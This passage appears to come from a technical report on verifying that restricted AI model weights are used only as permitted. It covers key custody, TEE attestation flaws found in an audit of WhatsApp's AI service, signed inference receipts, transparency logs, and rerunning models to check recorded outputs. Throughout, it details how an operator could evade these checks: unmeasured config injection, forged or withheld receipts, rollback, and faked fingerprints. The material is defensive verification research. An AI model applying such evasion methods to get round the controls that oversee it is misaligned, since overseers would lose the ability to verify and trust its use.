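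With two custodians, either can halt the model by refusing to release its share of the key, and losing one share makes the weights unusable. Other schemes create three shares, any two of which are enough to recover the key, so the weights remain usable if one is lost. If the operator, the verifier and a neutral body hold one share each, the operator needs to corrupt only the neutral body to get the key. If outsiders hold all three shares, the operator has to corrupt two of them. Adding custodians doesn't help against a forged attestation, because they would all rely on the same chip's signature and could all accept the same forgery.

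Short-lived keys limit how long a mistake lasts. *Weight Custody Manifest*, a specification that OPAQUE released in September 2026 as a developer preview, combines them with a policy on who may decrypt the weights. According to the Agentic AI Foundation page, the manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the evidence that the platform must supply. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The broker decides in advance which manifest to accept, since an operator could otherwise write a lenient one and sign it with its own keys. After first receiving the key, the serving program must renew its authorisation regularly. If the authorisation lapses, the program must stop serving and wipe its key.

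If the verifier discovers a flaw and refuses further renewals, the example server could still answer up to a million queries with daily renewal, or about 42,000 with hourly renewal. Expiry works only if the program has a clock that the operator can't turn back. The program must also wipe its own key, which it may not do if an attacker has taken it over. Siddique acknowledges that changing a status in Python code does not prove that a production server has erased its memory. Expiry doesn't help if the operator has already extracted the data key, because that key still opens the old file.

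As another precaution for very risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights, and logging every use of it. Servers that run for weeks need few key releases, so a verifier could have someone approve each one by hand. Frequent renewals would conflict with keeping the service offline, since they require it to be online nearly all the time.

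OPAQUE has offered some evidence that its design works. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the company says it carried out the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at two cloud providers. It also says two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files.

The public demonstration tests much less. It runs the broker and the serving program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. A separate suite of 91 checks also passed, but it uses made-up certificate authorities and skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. A reader can therefore confirm that the decision logic behaves as specified, but not that a real chip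 protects the key, a real GPU passes the check, or the wiping works. Siddique describes the suite as a self-test, not an independent certification.

### What the measurement leaves out

Even a broker that works perfectly will release the key to the wrong software if the measurement omits something that changes the software's behaviour. For example, an operator can turn off logging by changing a setting, launch argument or file that the measurement doesn't cover, without breaking the hash function.

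Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, found several gaps of this kind in a service Meta had built to summarise WhatsApp messages with a language model running inside TEEs. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the service before launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review, with full access to the source code and the deployed machines. The setting is close to the regulatory case because the expected attackers include employees of the company that wrote the software and owns the hardware. The verifier is the user's phone, which checks the attestation before it sends any messages.

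The consultants reported 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. One involved a disk of configuration files that the host machine gave the confidential virtual machine at startup. The measurement didn't cover this disk. One of the files set environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, tells Linux to load extra code into a program. An employee could have used it to load a malicious file from the same disk, replace the main service with a copy that recorded users' messages, and still pass attestation.

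The measurement also left out the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. In a virtual machine, the host supplies these tables, and they can contain small programs that the kernel runs during start-up. The host could therefore have altered the running software without changing its measurement. The consultants demonstrated the attack by writing a table for a fake device and using it to place a value of their choice in the protected machine's memory.

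Meta closed the two gaps differently. For the hardware tables, a new bootloader compares what the host supplies with an expected hash, which is now part of the measurement. The configuration disk's contents are still not measured, but the program accepts only a fixed set of variables, with short values and no unusual characters. Measuring an input is safer because the verifier can see exactly what it was. But some inputs, such as network addresses, differ from machine to machine, and measuring them would give every server its own measurement, so a designer has to restrict them instead. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers to treat anything they don't measure as potentially hostile.

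Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI services, puts the hash of its configuration file into the measured launch command, as Gloria Z describes. A small program then runs before anything else, enforces the settings in that file and collects the GPUs' attestations. This extends the measurement to much of what happens just after launch. Later changes are harder to rule out, because an attacker who takes over the running kernel can replace a program that the hardware has already measured. Designers therefore remove command shells, tools for installing software and anything else that could make such changes easier.

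Model files can cause the same trouble. Meta's service originally loaded its weights from a format called pickle, which can contain program code as well as numbers, so opening a tampered file could have run code that no reviewer had approved. Hess and colleagues also found that Meta hashed the contents of the files in a model or prompt package but not their names. Their example has one file of instructions for long conversations and another for short ones, with the hash

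H(H("LONG PROMPT"), H("SHORT PROMPT")).

An employee could rename the files without changing the hash, so that the service used the short-conversation prompt for long conversations. The audit's summary lists this problem as resolved, but its detailed table lists it as unresolved and includes Meta's reasons for not fixing it. If a system for restricted weights had the same flaw, an operator could swap an approved safety prompt for a harmless-looking file that reviewers had ignored.

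Other findings concerned the attestation checks. The phone's request contained no fresh random number, so anyone who broke into one protected machine and copied its key could have impersonated the service from then on. The phone took the firmware version from the attestation report instead of AMD's certificate, so compromised firmware could have reported a newer version number than its real one. The servers did not verify the GPUs' attestations, so a malicious device could have posed as a GPU in confidential mode, recorded the data and passed them to a real GPU in ordinary mode. Meta fixed all three, though at the time of the review it had not yet added a check for revoked GPU reference values.

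Meta resolved 16 of the 28 problems and partly resolved four. The eight it left unresolved were low-severity or informational. Trail of Bits regards the problems as mistakes in one implementation, not flaws in the idea of a TEE, but expects other systems to repeat them. Its consultants did not attempt physical attacks, so the audit doesn't show how well the system would resist an operator who opens the machines. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which describes the design, has been revised since, and the current system may differ.

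One of the partly resolved problems was the lack of a reproducible build. At first, engineers compiled the bootloader by hand and stored it where a single developer could replace it. Hess and colleagues imagine a developer who changes the bootloader so that it checks only the first four bytes of the next component's 32-byte hash. Ordinary tests would still pass. The developer would need about 2^32, or 4.3 billion, attempts to make a malicious component with matching bytes, which an ordinary computer can manage. The altered bootloader's measurement would be properly approved and published, and every later attestation would be correct. Meta has since automated its builds and recorded where each part comes from, which gives its security staff a way to catch such a change. When the review ended, outsiders still could not rebuild the whole image from source.

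## Keeping a signed record of every query

The key broker doesn't record queries, so the serving software has to record them in a form that an outsider can check later. An *inference receipt* is a signed record of one query that links hashes of the model, the input and the output.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a detailed format for such receipts. Version 02, from July 2026, is one person's Internet-Draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft isn't a standard and has several competing proposals, so the details may change. It is still a useful example because Tsyrulnikov states plainly what a receipt can't prove.

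### What a receipt contains

Serving software inside a TEE writes a receipt after each query. The format has 16 required fields and two optional ones. Some fields identify the receipt, including those for the issuer, the time and a random 16-byte identifier. Others give the model's name, version and hash, and the hashes of the request and the response. Two fields about the platform hold a hash of the attestation document and a copy of the hardware's measurements. The remaining fields include a sequence number, the version of the policy in force, the running time and the peak memory use.

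A receipt usually takes less than a kilobyte, so the example server would produce under a gigabyte of them a day. The operator also has to keep the text of the queries and answers, because nobody can turn a hash back into text. At about four characters per token, that adds four gigabytes a day. An agreement should treat missing text as a breach, because otherwise the operator could delete any text it wanted to hide.

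Tsyrulnikov sets a fixed order for checking a receipt:

1. Check the outer structure, including the size (at most 65,536 bytes) and the type of signature.
2. Check the signature against the software's public key, which the verifier must obtain separately.
3. Read the fields, and reject the receipt if a required field is missing or an unknown one is present.
4. Apply the verifier's own policy, such as an expected model hash, a maximum age or a ban on repeated identifiers.

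The verifier must not interpret any field until the signature has passed, so a forger's data never reaches the code that reads the fields.

A receipt that passes all four steps is a well-formed record signed with a particular key. Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting this result as proof that the query ran in a TEE. To prove that, the verifier must also obtain the attestation document and check it much as a key broker would, then confirm that it contains the key that signed the receipt and that its measurements match those in the receipt.

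### Which fields a verifier can check

The signature covers every field but shows only that the software wrote them. Tsyrulnikov sorts the fields into three trust classes by what other evidence a verifier can check them against.

*Self-asserted* fields, which include the time, the sequence number and the policy version, are backed only by the software's signature. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for example, the clock comes from the host machine, so an operator who owns the host can set it. The sample receipt in the draft lists a peak memory use of 0 megabytes, which is impossible for a running model, yet it passes all four steps. The policy version matters more for restricted weights. Software could write "policy-2026.02" in every receipt while applying an older, looser rule, so a verifier should determine which rule applied from the measurement of the software that enforces it.

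A verifier can check other fields against outside data. It can compare the model hash with the hash of a weights file it has already examined. If the operator hands over a query and its answer, the verifier can hash both and compare the results with the request and response hashes. A match shows that the operator handed over the text the software recorded.

The measurements and the hash of the attestation document belong to the third class, which a verifier can check *against the attestation*. The software copied the measurements into the receipt and could have written anything, so they count as hardware evidence only after the verifier has compared them with the attestation document.

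Even then, the software selects which measurements to include. On Intel's TDX, a kind of TEE that protects a whole virtual machine, the required fields cover the platform, while those that identify the application are optional. A verifier that accepts a receipt without the optional fields might be unable to identify which serving program ran.

### Tying the signing key to the software

A valid signature is of little use if the verifier doesn't know who holds the key. The IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), one of the rival drafts, notes that a public key carried inside a receipt establishes the receipt's integrity but not who issued it.

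Suppose the operator creates a key on an ordinary laptop and signs receipts for harmless queries that never took place. It copies the measurements and the attestation hash from a genuine server. The signatures are valid and the attestation document is genuine, but the attested server did not make the signatures.

To prevent this, the serving software generates the receipt key inside the TEE and gets the public half into an attestation, as it does with its encryption key during key release. On Nitro Enclaves, the software puts the public key in a free field of the attestation document. TDX leaves only 64 bytes free, so the software fills them with a hash of exactly that length:

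SHA-512(label, platform, protocol version, connection key, receipt key, nonce, other evidence).

The verifier recomputes this hash from the stated inputs and rejects the attestation if the result differs. The laptop's key fails this test because no genuine attestation contains it.

Tsyrulnikov also requires the software to use the key only for receipts. Otherwise an operator might get the software to sign another kind of message and pass it off as a receipt. An operator who extracts the key from the TEE can still sign false receipts and present the original attestation with them. Replacing the key often limits how many receipts one theft puts in doubt.

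Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, has written software that produces and checks these receipts, but it fully checks only those from Nitro. On TDX, each receipt points to a start-up attestation that doesn't contain the receipt key. The key is in a separate attestation, and version 1 doesn't define how to combine the two. Those receipts are therefore signed logs without proof of a TEE under the draft's rules. The only GPU platform Cyntrisec tested uses TDX, so the format's full benefit isn't yet available for large models.

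### Reused and backdated receipts

An operator can misuse a genuine receipt by submitting it twice. On Tuesday, for example, it could resubmit Monday's receipt for a harmless query to account for time spent on a forbidden one. The verifier can catch this by storing every identifier it has received, which would take only 16 megabytes a day for the example server.

Alternatively, whoever wants the assurance can supply a nonce, a fresh random number like the one used in attestation, for the software to copy into the receipt. A nonce is convincing only to the party that chose it, because a later auditor can't tell whether it was new at the time. In the regulatory case, the operator's own staff may be sending the queries and therefore choosing the nonces, so the regulator would learn nothing from them.

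Compromised software could also sign receipts in advance or give them false times. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) guards against false times with a timestamp from an independent authority, which shows that a record existed by a certain moment. Tsyrulnikov suggests that users who don't trust the machine's clock could add *epoch markers*, values that an outside party issues at intervals. If a receipt contains the 3:00 marker and has an outside timestamp of 3:10, the software must have signed it between those times. The model may still have run earlier, because compromised software can wait before it signs.

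### What a valid receipt leaves open

A receipt usually relies on an attestation made when the software started. If the example server runs for thirty days, its last receipts rely on a month-old measurement. An attacker who took over the running software on the tenth day could keep signing receipts that pass every check. More frequent attestation would help only if the new measurements cover whatever the attacker changed.

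The model hash identifies the model's files, but the computation the server runs may not match them exactly. Serving software often stores the weights with fewer bits per number (quantisation) or merges arithmetic steps to save time, and either can change the results slightly. The hash also doesn't prove that the software loaded those files, so the verifier has to check this by reviewing the loading code.

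Version 1 covers only the processor's TEE, so Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that a GPU was in confidential mode. A key broker that checks every GPU before releasing the key partly fills this gap, but the evidence is then in the broker's records, not the receipt.

The most serious gap is that malicious software can sign false hashes. It could answer a forbidden query and put the hashes of a harmless query and answer in the receipt. The receipt format doesn't prevent this, so the verifier has to review the approved software and rely on the TEE to keep the operator from changing it. Even if the hashes are accurate, they don't show that the model would produce that response to that request. Re-execution can test this.

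The format also has no separate fields for the system prompt, retrieved documents, tools or sampling settings, though Tsyrulnikov lists most of these for a possible later version. Its single request hash covers whatever the serving software treats as the request. An agreement on restricted weights would have to specify that the request includes everything the rule covers. Bicakci's design is stricter on this point because it hashes the complete input inside the TEE, including the system prompt, the scoring rules and the applicant's document.

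### Two designs that bind more together

Two research systems add features that the AIR format lacks. The first, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), links each answer to an earlier safety test of the model. The developer sends its encrypted weights to a TEE, and an auditor sends encrypted test code and data. The TEE runs the test and publishes an attestation that binds the model and the test to the score. When the model is later deployed, another TEE checks that its weights have the same hash as the tested ones. This TEE returns each answer with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

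If the developer quantises the model before testing, a TEE can also do this step and attest that the smaller model came from the original. This removes some of the uncertainty about what a model hash means. But a good test score doesn't show that the rule allowed a particular query. The attestation for each query also goes to the user rather than into a log, so a regulator sees it only if the user hands it over. Schnabl and colleagues leave replay prevention to whoever builds a real system.

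Their prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Nitro Enclaves without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU server, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU server's $0.12. (The paper's headline ratio of 21.7 matches its figures for an ordinary processor without an enclave.) Most of the difference comes from running without a GPU. NVIDIA has more recently measured a performance loss of a few per cent from confidential mode on its GPUs, so a new version that uses them should cost far less.

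Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, record more of what happens to each query. Their system lets parties who distrust one another ask a model questions about private data. It produces a chain of attestations:

- The first covers the weights, including any adapter.
- The second covers a party's input.
- The third covers the system prompt, the output and the two earlier attestations.
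- The fourth covers the verdict of a monitor, a second model that checks the output for private data.

If the monitor flags the output, another model rewrites it, and a fifth attestation covers the new text. Because each attestation includes earlier ones, nobody can change the model or an input without invalidating the later ones.

For restricted weights, a designer could replace the privacy monitor with the permitted-use gate. As with KNOX, the record would show what the gate decided, but not that the decision was correct. In one of the three applications Duddu and He tested, the privacy monitor caught between 75% and 95% of actual leaks, depending on the main model.

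They ran these tests on a server with one NVIDIA H100, and a verifier checks both Intel's and NVIDIA's certificates. The designs compare as follows:

| Does the record cover ... | Tsyrulnikov | Schnabl and colleagues | Duddu and He |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model, prompt and answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the system prompt as a separate item? | No | No | Yes |
| the score in an earlier safety test? | No | Yes | No |
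| a monitor's verdict? | No | No | Yes |
| the GPU? | No | Not in the prototype | Yes |

Duddu and He also measured how much time the records take. Hashing the weights took about a minute for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. At the same rate, the example model's 200 gigabytes would take roughly 12 minutes, so it makes sense to hash the weights once at start-up, as they do. In one application, getting a new attestation from the hardware each time added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. Signing with a key that the hardware had attested once added only 0.003% to 0.005%, so an operator can't reasonably refuse to keep receipts because of the time it takes to sign them.

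### Building the log

An operator that keeps its own receipts can delete those that show unpermitted queries. A transparency log lets the verifier detect deletions by providing one short value that commits the operator to all the receipts so far.

The usual structure is a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes. The log hashes each receipt, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, called the root. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of four receipts, then

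root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d)).

Changing any receipt changes the root. To prove that the third receipt is in the log, the operator supplies d and H(a, b). The verifier hashes the receipt to get c, computes H(c, d), hashes H(a, b) together with that result, and compares the final hash with the root. This *inclusion proof* reveals only hashes of the other receipts, though short, guessable prompts need extra protection.

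Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of receipts the tree can hold. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of one million receipts needs at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a year's 365 million receipts, the proof would need 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log contains the whole of an older one. Suppose the verifier kept the root above, and the log has since gained two receipts with hashes e and f. The new root is

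H(old root, H(e, f)).

The operator supplies H(e, f), and the verifier combines it with the old root it kept to compute the new root. If the operator has deleted or altered one of the first four receipts, the computed root won't match the operator's new root. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof is still about as short as an inclusion proof.

This protection begins only when the verifier receives a root. If the operator sends one root a day, it has up to a day to decide which of that day's million receipts to include. If it sends one every minute, it can drop or replace only the last minute's receipts, about 700, without leaving evidence.

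An operator could also keep two logs, showing one to the regulator and the other to customers. Each log would pass its own consistency proofs. Independent *witnesses* make this harder. A witness stores the last root it signed, checks a consistency proof for the next one, and never signs two different roots for a log of the same size. If there are five witnesses and everyone accepts only roots signed by at least four, two conflicting roots would need eight signatures between them. At least three witnesses would have to sign both, so the operator would have to corrupt at least three of the five.

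Witnesses add little when a single regulator does all the checking and receives every root directly. They matter more for a treaty with many members, each of which might see a different log. Witnesses see only hashes and the number of receipts, so a neutral state could act as a witness without learning what anyone asked.

Bicakci recommends keeping a log of this kind for grant evaluations and publishing the list of approved software and rules in a transparency log, so that the funding agency could not later change what had counted as approved. Bicakci adds that an agency that maintains its own list has a conflict of interest, and prefers that an independent body maintain it.

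### Records that never reach the log

An append-only log can omit queries. Suppose the example server answers a million queries and the operator submits receipts for only 990,000 of them. Every inclusion and consistency proof will still pass, because the other 10,000 receipts were never in the log. Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that a transparency log can't detect a receipt that nobody submitted. The draft lists possible remedies, including counters, mandatory submission and session manifests, but leaves their design to others.

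The software can number its receipts with a counter, so that a verifier who finds 4,211 and 4,213 in the log can ask for 4,212. AIR receipts include a counter, but it resets whenever the software restarts, and Tsyrulnikov doesn't treat a gap as a reason to reject a receipt. Even if the counter works correctly, the operator can withhold the last receipts of a session, or the whole session, without leaving a gap between numbers.

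The operator may also be able to save the state of the virtual machine, run a forbidden query as number 4,212, and restore the saved state. The next harmless query is then logged as number 4,212, leaving no gap. Schnabl and colleagues consider an attacker who can perform such rollbacks. A hardware counter that only goes up would expose the rollback, because the harmless query would become number 4,213 and the log would have no number 4,212. The verifier can find missing sessions by comparing the log with the key broker's list of launches, as long as each launch needs a new key release.

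Mandatory submission is stronger. The serving software sends each receipt to a log outside the operator's control and releases the answer only after checking an inclusion proof. At about 12 queries a second, the log could add receipts in one-second batches, so a user would wait roughly a second longer. The attested software has to do the check itself. A customer who wants a complete log can refuse answers that come without a proof, but an operator that sends itself a forbidden query will accept them.

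This method has practical drawbacks. If the log goes offline, the model stops answering, so whoever runs the log can switch the model off. A rival state would object to this for the same reason it would object to a foreign key holder. The software also can't stream an answer word by word, as chatbots normally do, because it can't hash a response until it is finished. An operator could read most of a streamed answer and then cut the power before the software wrote a receipt. The software can avoid this problem by logging a hash of the request before it starts and a hash of the response when it finishes. The verifier can then look for requests that have no matching response, as it would with the attempts and outcomes in Kamimura's format.

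A session manifest is a signed summary that the software writes when it shuts down, listing the number of receipts in the session and the root of their Merkle tree. It lets the verifier detect whether the operator has withheld the last few receipts. But the software can't write a manifest if it crashes, and the operator can cause a crash by unplugging the server. After a thirty-day session, that could leave the verifier without a total for 30 million queries. Writing a manifest every hour would reduce that to at most about 42,000 queries. The verifier would also need to know how often such servers normally crash, because an operator could hide a few deliberate power cuts among many accidental faults.

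The three remedies work best together, with the key broker's list showing which sessions to expect. All three depend on the approved software writing the receipts, so they can't detect a copy of the weights running in other software.

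## Checking recorded outputs by running the model again

A receipt can carry the hash of the right model next to an answer that the model never produced. A verifier can test for this by re-execution, which means running the recorded query again and comparing the result with the record. The operator has to supply the data behind the receipt's hashes, including the weights, the complete input and the settings, along with the random seed, the number from which the software derives all its random choices. Once the seed is fixed, the choice of each token is no longer random, so a second run should give the same answer or very nearly the same.

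Checking an answer takes less time than writing it. A model writes one token at a time, but a verifier already has the whole answer and can feed it in with the prompt, so the model scores every position in one pass. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), this is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer. Because the model is given the recorded tokens, a mismatch at one position doesn't change the text that follows.

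Re-execution can expose the use of a different model, altered weights, false settings or data hidden in the choice of words. It also finds unintentional mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug that, for weeks, kept Anthropic's servers from choosing the most likely tokens.

Rerunning the model tests whether the recorded outputs are accurate. It does not show whether the queries were permitted, since a truthful record of a forbidden query will pass, or whether the log is complete, since an unrecorded run leaves nothing to rerun.

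The operator shouldn't choose the seed, because it could try a thousand seeds, record only the one whose answer it likes, and still pass the test. The verifier also needs access to the weights, which most operators won't hand over, so the rerun has to happen in an isolated evaluation environment.

### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00 and four copies of 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each step gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.016, and 1.00 + 0.016 rounds to 1.02. If this total is the model's score for the word "repair", and "patch" scores 1.01, the model outputs "patch" with the first order and "repair" with the second.

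A GPU adds thousands of numbers by dividing them among many small units and combining the partial sums. How the numbers are divided depends on the *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic. The serving software uses different kernels for different batch sizes, and the batch size, the number of queries the server processes together, changes from moment to moment. Different generations of chip also group the numbers differently.

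*Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that the differences start out small in embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Changing the batch size moved those numbers by about 10^-7 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^-4 in 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU. In a model that writes text, such differences occasionally change which of two closely scored tokens the model picks, and then the rest of the answer changes too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the same prompt 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different answers, even though it always took its highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random.

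Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that very little of this variation is random. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit, even on different physical cards rented from two companies, when the type of GPU, the software versions, the number format, the division of the model among GPUs and the batch size stayed the same. The number of other queries in the batch affected the results, but their content never did. Changing between major versions of NVIDIA's software shifted the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. Cankaya found true randomness only in *atomic* additions, where parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In these tests, such additions occurred only in some kernels for models whose weights are stored as integers.

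### Making reruns identical

One solution is to fix the order of every addition that affects the result. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) introduces a library called RepOps that does this. Multiplying two matrices requires many separate sums. RepOps lets the GPU compute different sums in parallel but adds the terms within each sum one after another.

This makes the GPU slower. On an NVIDIA A100, RepOps added 58% to the running time of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and on an older, smaller T4 it added 218%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, run on an A100 with more memory, it added 98%. With 98% overhead, the example server would answer about 505,000 queries a day instead of a million. RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, so it couldn't run the example model.

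When rerunning a model reproduces its outputs exactly, disputes take little computation to settle. In Verde, two parties who report different outputs each hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in the run. A referee finds the first operation where the parties' input hashes match but their output hashes differ, and recomputes only that operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee reaches the right answer as long as one party is honest. Under a treaty, the operator and the verifier could each run the query, and a neutral state with modest equipment could decide between them.

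Another solution reduces throughput less but removes only the effect of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many queries run together. Cankaya estimates that they reduce throughput by about 20%, which would leave the example server with 800,000 queries a day. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims that similar kernels for its V4 models have minimal overhead. Different types of GPU can still produce different results with batch-invariant kernels, so the verifier still has to match the operator's hardware and software.

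Cankaya proposes leaving the serving software as it is and recording whatever the verifier needs to reproduce its rounding:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format that the server used
- the division of the model among GPUs
- the versions of all software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes while the server runs, and logging it takes one integer per step. Servers that process new prompts and generate answers in the same step must log a little more. The operator must also avoid atomic additions, because their results can't be reproduced from a log.

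The verifier doesn't necessarily need the same type of GPU as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. It had to copy small quirks of the hardware, and for one function it uses a four-gigabyte table of the chip's results. In a test on an attention block (one of the main components of a language model) from the small model Qwen3-4B, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values for a text of 4,000 tokens. The program is slow, and it doesn't yet cover other manufacturers' chips or the mixture-of-experts design that most of the largest models use.

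Exact matching can also expose some unlogged queries. If the operator declares a batch of eight but adds a ninth query, the extra query may change the rounding of the other eight, so their records won't match a rerun with a batch of eight. A match is useful but unreliable evidence that the log is complete. In Cankaya's tests, some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, gave the same results, and for reading prompts the effect disappeared above about 4,000 tokens. A hidden query that runs in its own batch doesn't affect the other answers at all. Batch-invariant kernels remove this evidence entirely, so a verifier might have reason to forbid them, even though they make ordinary reruns easier.

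### Scoring the differences

If the verifier can't reproduce the operator's setup exactly, it can measure how far a recorded answer departs from the rerun and ask whether rounding could explain the gap. Karvonen and colleagues call their version of this test Token-DiFR. It relies on how vLLM, a widely used serving program, picks each token. The program adds a random number to the score of every possible token and takes the token with the highest total:

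total(i) = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature (the setting for the degree of randomness), and gᵢ is the random number, which the seed determines. The verifier recomputes the totals with the same seed. If its own winner is v and the operator recorded t, the difference is

d = total(v) − total(t).

When the two tokens agree, d is zero. Suppose "repair" has a total of 12.31 and "patch" has 12.30. If the operator recorded "patch", d is 0.01, and rounding is a plausible explanation. If "patch" had a total of 9.30, the difference of 3.01 would be much harder to explain. The verifier caps extreme values, averages d over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

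Karvonen and colleagues tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters and on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion. They used 2,000 prompts and two types of NVIDIA GPU, the A100 and the H200. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched. They then deliberately introduced faults, such as storing the weights with 4 bits per number instead of 16, or storing the model's working memory of the conversation (the "KV cache") with 8 bits. The table below shows the results for the 30-billion-parameter model, the hardest of the three, and includes Activation-DiFR, a related test of the model's internal values. A score of 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means no better than chance. The scores count only thresholds that raise false alarms on less than 1% of honest batches.

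| Fault | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 2 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.587 | 1.000 | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.507 | 0.506 |
| Temperature of 1.1, not 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.508 | 0.507 |

The paper's main claim, a score above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, is based on a more lenient measure that counts every false-alarm rate. At about 500 output tokens per answer, the example server produces 10,000 tokens in about 20 answers, so even the slower detections are practical. Token-DiFR adds almost no overhead for the operator, because the log needs only the text, the settings and the seed.

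Token-DiFR missed the small temperature change because honest runs from different GPUs were pooled, which made the normal range wide enough to include it. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the operator, Token-DiFR detected the change within a few thousand tokens. An older test, cross-entropy, measures how unlikely the recorded tokens are on average. It needs no seed and detected the temperature change even with pooled GPUs. But Karvonen and colleagues showed that an operator running 4-bit weights can pass this test by adjusting the temperature until the average falls within the normal range.

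Setting a threshold also requires deciding how much honest variation to accept. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the average difference was 0.06 for an honest run in a different program, Hugging Face's, and 0.05 for the run with 4-bit weights. A threshold on this average that accepted the first would also accept the second. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model because they considered the variation too large to treat as harmless. An agreement could avoid the problem by specifying the permitted software and hardware in advance.

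A high score can mislead because it shows only that the operator's setup differs from the verifier's, and someone then has to find out why. In a test of five commercial services running Llama 3.1 8B, two scored roughly as their advertised number formats would suggest, and three diverged more. Two of those three used an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference.

False alarms also add up, so a verifier that tests 1,000 batches a day with a 1% false-alarm rate should expect ten of them daily. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya notes that a failed rerun can mean a false record, a different workload or a technical fault. An operator that can always blame a malfunction has little reason to fear detection, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants the parties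 to study typical false alarms beforehand and agree on how an investigation proceeds.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

When a model with 4-bit weights picks the same token as the original model, comparing tokens does not reveal the substitution. The model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each token, still differ slightly from the original's. A server can save a short fingerprint of the activations for the verifier to compare with the rerun. An ordinary hash would work as the fingerprint only if reruns were exact to the last bit.

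*TOPLOC* (2025) encodes the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 gigabytes a day if the example server fingerprinted all its tokens. *TOPLOC* reports that it detected every change of model, prompt or number format in its tests without a false alarm, but Karvonen and colleagues say that its single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantisation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used the method to check answers generated on computers the organisers didn't trust. Checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating the answers.

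Activation-DiFR instead multiplies the activations a by a random matrix P to get a much shorter list,

f = P × a.

The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two lists. Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a few numbers can represent several thousand. To detect the 8-bit KV cache with a score of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed about 0.3 bytes per token when both sides used H200s, and *TOPLOC* needed about 0.6. When the operator used an A100 and the verifier an H200, these figures rose to 7.25 and 32 bytes for the 30-billion-parameter model.

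Fingerprints show that the model would produce these activations when given this text, but a serious weakness is that they don't show the model generated the text. An operator can write any answer it likes, run the model over it and save valid fingerprints, which is why the table shows Activation-DiFR missing a wrong seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining it with Token-DiFR for critical applications. They also argue that a cheat who runs a cheaper model gains nothing by forging fingerprints, because forging them requires running the proper model too. That argument applies to a commercial host that wants to save money, but it matters little for a state that wants forbidden answers and has spare computing power.

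The machine that does the rerun might return false results. Cankaya's *System Overview* proposes giving it the input and the tokens but withholding the operator's fingerprint. A small trusted device then compares the two fingerprints. The rerun machine doesn't have the value it would need to fake, so the verifier can use fast commercial GPUs that it doesn't fully trust.

### Data hidden in approved answers

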